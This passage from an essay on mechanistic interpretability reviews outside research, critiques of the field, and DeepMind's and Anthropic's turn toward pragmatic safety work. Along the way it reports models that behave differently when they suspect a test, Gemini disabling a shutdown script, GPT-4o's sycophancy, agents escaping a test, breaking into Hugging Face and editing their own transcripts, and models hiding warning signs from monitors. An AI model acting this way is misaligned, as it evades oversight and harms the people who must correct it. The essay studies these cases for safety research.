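Extrapolating from small models to large ones is still risky. The Pythia comparison covered an 18-fold range of sizes, while Amazon Ergo is about 140 times as large as Llama 3.1 8B. Some mechanisms are also missing from small models. High-norm patches appeared only in the three largest of six DINOv2 models, and analysts can't learn how Claude recognises a safety test by studying a model that never does so. Analysts can use a small model to decide where to look and what to test in a specific large one, but someone with access to the large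 model has to run the test.

### What outsiders have contributed

*Mechanist*, by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), most of them at universities, describes an AI system that studied how models keep facts apart from people's beliefs. The system chose the question and designed the experiments itself. Suppose a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. A model may give the wrong place when asked where the final is, or when asked where James thinks it is. The system found that different attention heads in Pythia-1B handle the two questions. Zeroing one head reduced accuracy about James's belief from 86% to 34%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. Zeroing three others reduced accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about the belief to 100%, which suggests that the two sets of heads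 compete. The system used Pythia and OLMo because it needed training checkpoints to see when the heads formed. Zeroing can exaggerate a head's importance, so the test is worth repeating with each head's output replaced by its average.

inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's neuron test on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, even when they need a smaller share of their neurons.

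Tigges and colleagues called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues corrected this label while investigating why their agent disagreed with it. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still fit the "Mary and John" prompts for which Tigges and colleagues proposed it, but it poorly describes what the head does in general.

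The most widely used contribution from outside analysts is probably TransformerLens, a tool that Neel Nanda began in 2022 as an independent researcher. CircuitKIT runs on it, as do the agents that Khan and Haklay's teams built.

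## The dispute over what the understanding is worth

Knowing which attention head in Pythia-1B handles James's beliefs about the World Cup isn't useful in itself. People who look for such mechanisms hope to predict what models will do on new inputs, diagnose failures, and use what models have learned to understand the world. Many also think how these networks work is worth knowing even if nobody can use the knowledge. Critics reply that years of this research have achieved little, and two of the largest laboratories have recently moved away from trying to understand whole networks.

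### Predicting what a model will do

Analysts have already used mechanisms to make correct predictions, though mostly small ones. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted from the "Mary and John" circuit that repeating Mary's name would cause GPT-2 small to make errors. ARC's researchers worked out the error rate of a 10-parameter network from its weights. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chat models. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply, and it does.

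In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that the most valuable prediction would be of a failure nobody has seen yet. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. Gao compares working without that knowledge to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs. The reasoning is sound, but all the successes described above concern behaviours researchers had already chosen to study, and none gave a developer advance warning of a danger.

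### Diagnosing failures

The most striking example is Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but in over 80% of them its output mentioned that the scenario might be a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some just by comparing a sentence that introduced a scenario as fictional with one that introduced it as real. When they steered the model away from these directions, its output mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases. Most settings gave 0–5%, and random directions had neither effect.

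Even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases, and Anthropic's researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. But the original misbehaviour rate of zero clearly depended on the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

Nanda and colleagues admire this work but don't count it as mechanistic interpretability, because the researchers used the directions to control the model and understood little of what happened inside it. Sparse autoencoders did no better than a direction from one pair of prompts. The direction might also include something related to misconduct, in which case changing it would by itself cause misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this possible confound applies here, but knowing the mechanism would settle the matter.

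Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders helped them diagnose safety-relevant behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, including cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed the findings with independent methods.

People have diagnosed other failures without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) cites GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and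 the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. Potts defends the field on most points but says it still lacks a success story in safety.

There is a need for better evidence about what models are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry searched the 91-page report on the incident by the independent evaluator METR and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those that METR evaluated. METR couldn't query the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Activations would have been harder for the agents to edit, but nobody knows whether circuit analysis could have explained behaviour this complicated.

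### Learning from models, and about them

In an essay that Hendrycks and Hiscott later answered, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, often without giving biologists any insight into the patterns it uses. He writes that interpretability can help extract this knowledge. Language models provide little support for the idea so far. Llama adds numbers in a way that is surprising for a language model, but mathematicians already knew the trigonometry it uses. The idea is more plausible for a model that outperforms people in its field, because then there is something new to extract.

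Others value the science for its own sake, or expect uses that nobody can name yet. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Potts notes that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. These examples are persuasive partly because people forget the obscure subjects that never became useful.

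A finding also has to be true to have scientific value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses tested many spots in its brain without correcting for chance, so some spots seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Several interpretability methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The account of how induction heads copy text has passed enough tests to count as a lasting result, but many published circuits have not.

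### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field rests on a mistake. In their view, an AI model is a complex system with many weak connections among a huge number of parts, and its important properties appear only in the whole. They point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule, that nobody could understand biology from subatomic particles, and that few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

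The comparison with weather is weak. Air molecules are much alike, so forecasters can rely mostly on averages such as temperature and pressure, but the parts of a trained network have different functions. For example, the six neurons in Llama make it predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". Circuit analysts also usually work above the smallest scale, studying heads, neurons or directions rather than single weights.

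Biology arguably supports the other side. Biologists trace sickle-cell disease to a change in a single building block of haemoglobin, without deriving the body from particle physics. Potts adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. But Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, notes that scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. Analysts of a transformer can also read and change every activation, but ARC's researchers had the same access to their 432-parameter network and could only partly explain it.

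Psychology is a fairer comparison for some behaviours. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a driver who can't say why one parking space seemed better than the next, because too many small influences went into the choice. Nanda and colleagues think networks are partly like this. They see some legible structure containing the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. In their view, the field's successes have come from the legible part.

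Hendrycks and Hiscott make a better argument about the length of explanations. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

An explanation doesn't have to replace the model, though. A paragraph is enough to explain how induction heads continue any repeated sequence. How much an analyst must read depends on the question. Anthropic's researchers had to examine only a small part of the network to show that Claude uses a Texas step, but to show that a model will never deceive its users, they would have to rule out a contrary mechanism in the rest of the network. A reader of Gao's essay similarly argues that a perfect answer to any question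 requires showing that no hidden structure in the model invalidates it. The argument from length is therefore a much stronger objection to seeking guarantees of safety than to studying how a particular behaviour works.

### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Some of the failures they list have little to do with circuits. For instance, saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model. A more relevant example is from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

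Such work has since become much faster, provided someone has already trained the transcoders. Changes of format are still a problem, because automated methods find different circuits for variants of the "Mary and John" task.

Potts replies that interpretability has improved models. The discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, which are an alternative to transformers, and the discovery of registers improved vision transformers. Studies of how transformers represent position led to designs that can handle very long prompts. But Potts counts a lot of informal analysis as interpretability. Under a narrower definition, the field would get less credit for advances such as the gates that removed attention sinks.

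Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for instance to make a model more honest. They favour it partly because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. Individual parts can still be informative when a model works without them. GPT-2 small performs well without its name-mover heads, and Wang and colleagues found out why by studying the heads that take over. But the Sonnet 4.5 tests do support representation engineering, because the researchers succeeded with a roughly labelled direction and no circuit.

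### Google DeepMind's change of aim

Google DeepMind's team had reduced its work on sparse autoencoders by March 2025. In December it announced a broader change, from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its main aim is now to help ensure that artificial general intelligence goes well.

Nanda and colleagues explain that models have become more interesting to study, because some now show hints of scheming or recognise when they are being tested. They were also disappointed by the progress towards full understanding. Dictionaries still had large errors, self-repair made ablation results harder to interpret, and most methods worked poorly on agents and long chains of reasoning. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had found designs with smaller errors, but it couldn't say what a smaller error was good for. It learned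 more by trying to put the autoencoders to use.

The team now wants each project to have a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that indicates progress towards an aim for future ones. In one task, researchers try to find a goal that their colleagues have trained into a model. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, and uses complicated ones only if those fail.

Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should do undirected basic research, though they disagree among themselves about how much. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a prediction that would test what they have found. The team describes ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several and can't rule out that it would work. They are wary of toy models and GPT-2 small, where it is easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalise.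 The team continued to support outside work on mechanisms, and announced the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries three weeks later.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarizes Nanda's view as "probably dead" for the field's most ambitious vision. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh objects that understanding and success on tasks can't both remain goals, because the one that is easier to measure will crowd out the other. That is a real risk, but the team's earlier measure, the error of its autoencoders, hadn't tracked understanding very well either.

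### Anthropic's change of aim

Anthropic's team kept the larger ambition for longer. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presented the team's work on superposition as a foundation for bigger goals. Lindsey now says the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey argues mainly that this understanding is needed. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepMind's team could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown just by reading its written reasoning, but that may not work for future models. Claude and other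 models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic's team now spends more time investigating why.

Difficulty was also a factor. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to produce, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors, although they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence.

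The team will continue basic research on model cognition and on how models generalise from their training, but its main goal is no longer to break a model into parts and describe how they all interact. Its researchers still share methods that outsiders can use. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for the J++ lens and a demonstration on an open Qwen model.

### Whether full understanding is getting easier

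Gao thinks people have given up on full understanding too soon. Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads, each with 64 channels, for the "Mary and John" task, and didn't explain the MLPs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Their circuits also pass a slightly stricter test, in which everything outside the circuit takes its average value over all the training text rather than over prompts for one task. Gao says a day's work is often enough to understand such a circuit fully.

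Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, so they haven't shown that existing models are easy to explain. Neurons chosen at random from these models are also much less interpretable than those in the circuits. Gao guesses that researchers can extend the methods to existing models, and hopes to produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

Cammarata is optimistic about existing models. If most neurons are readable, analysts can study a network directly and have AI agents run large-scale experiments. That would speed up the work, but it wouldn't explain how thousands of neurons work together. Gao acknowledges that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests available.

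One commenter on Gao's essay gives another reason to persist. If developers keep changing a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may learn to hide the warning signs. Developers who understood the cause of the alarms could fix it instead. Henry cites some experimental support for this concern, a study in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed either access to the probe or control over training.

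### What the shift means for outsiders

Some of the laboratories' reasons apply to anyone who studies these models. Backup heads, long tails of small rules and errors in dictionaries cause as much trouble for a graduate student as for Google, so they are evidence that the problem itself is hard.

Other reasons depend on a laboratory's situation. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially in the next two to five. An academic with more time can reasonably bet on research that the team turns down. Laboratories are also better placed to do the practical work. Nanda and colleagues attribute part of the success of Lindsey's team to early access to new models and private training data, which outsiders don't have.

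The laboratories have left some good questions open, but outsiders should choose carefully among them. DeepMind's experience suggests that making autoencoders slightly more accurate is a poor use of time. It seems more promising to explain a small model completely, or to test whether neuron descriptions still work when thousands of them replace the real neurons at once. Both can be done on open models, and other people can check the results.

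Nanda and colleagues recommend practical problems to most newcomers, even those outside the large companies. Simple methods need little computing power, and researchers can train open models to show behaviours such as recognising when they are being tested. They also suspect that the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, though they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. They wrote this a year before Anthropic announced its own shift, and such overcrowding is less likely now.

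Outside groups have made different choices. Goodfire is focusing on neurons, and ARC on complete explanations of tiny networks. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a third plan, from the research group Transluce, to train one model on a large collection of experiments on another. People could then ask the first model, for instance, whether the second has an objective that it wouldn't reveal. This could work without anyone understanding a circuit, but people would need to know when to trust the answers. Well-tested mechanisms in open models could help by providing questions whose answers researchers already know.
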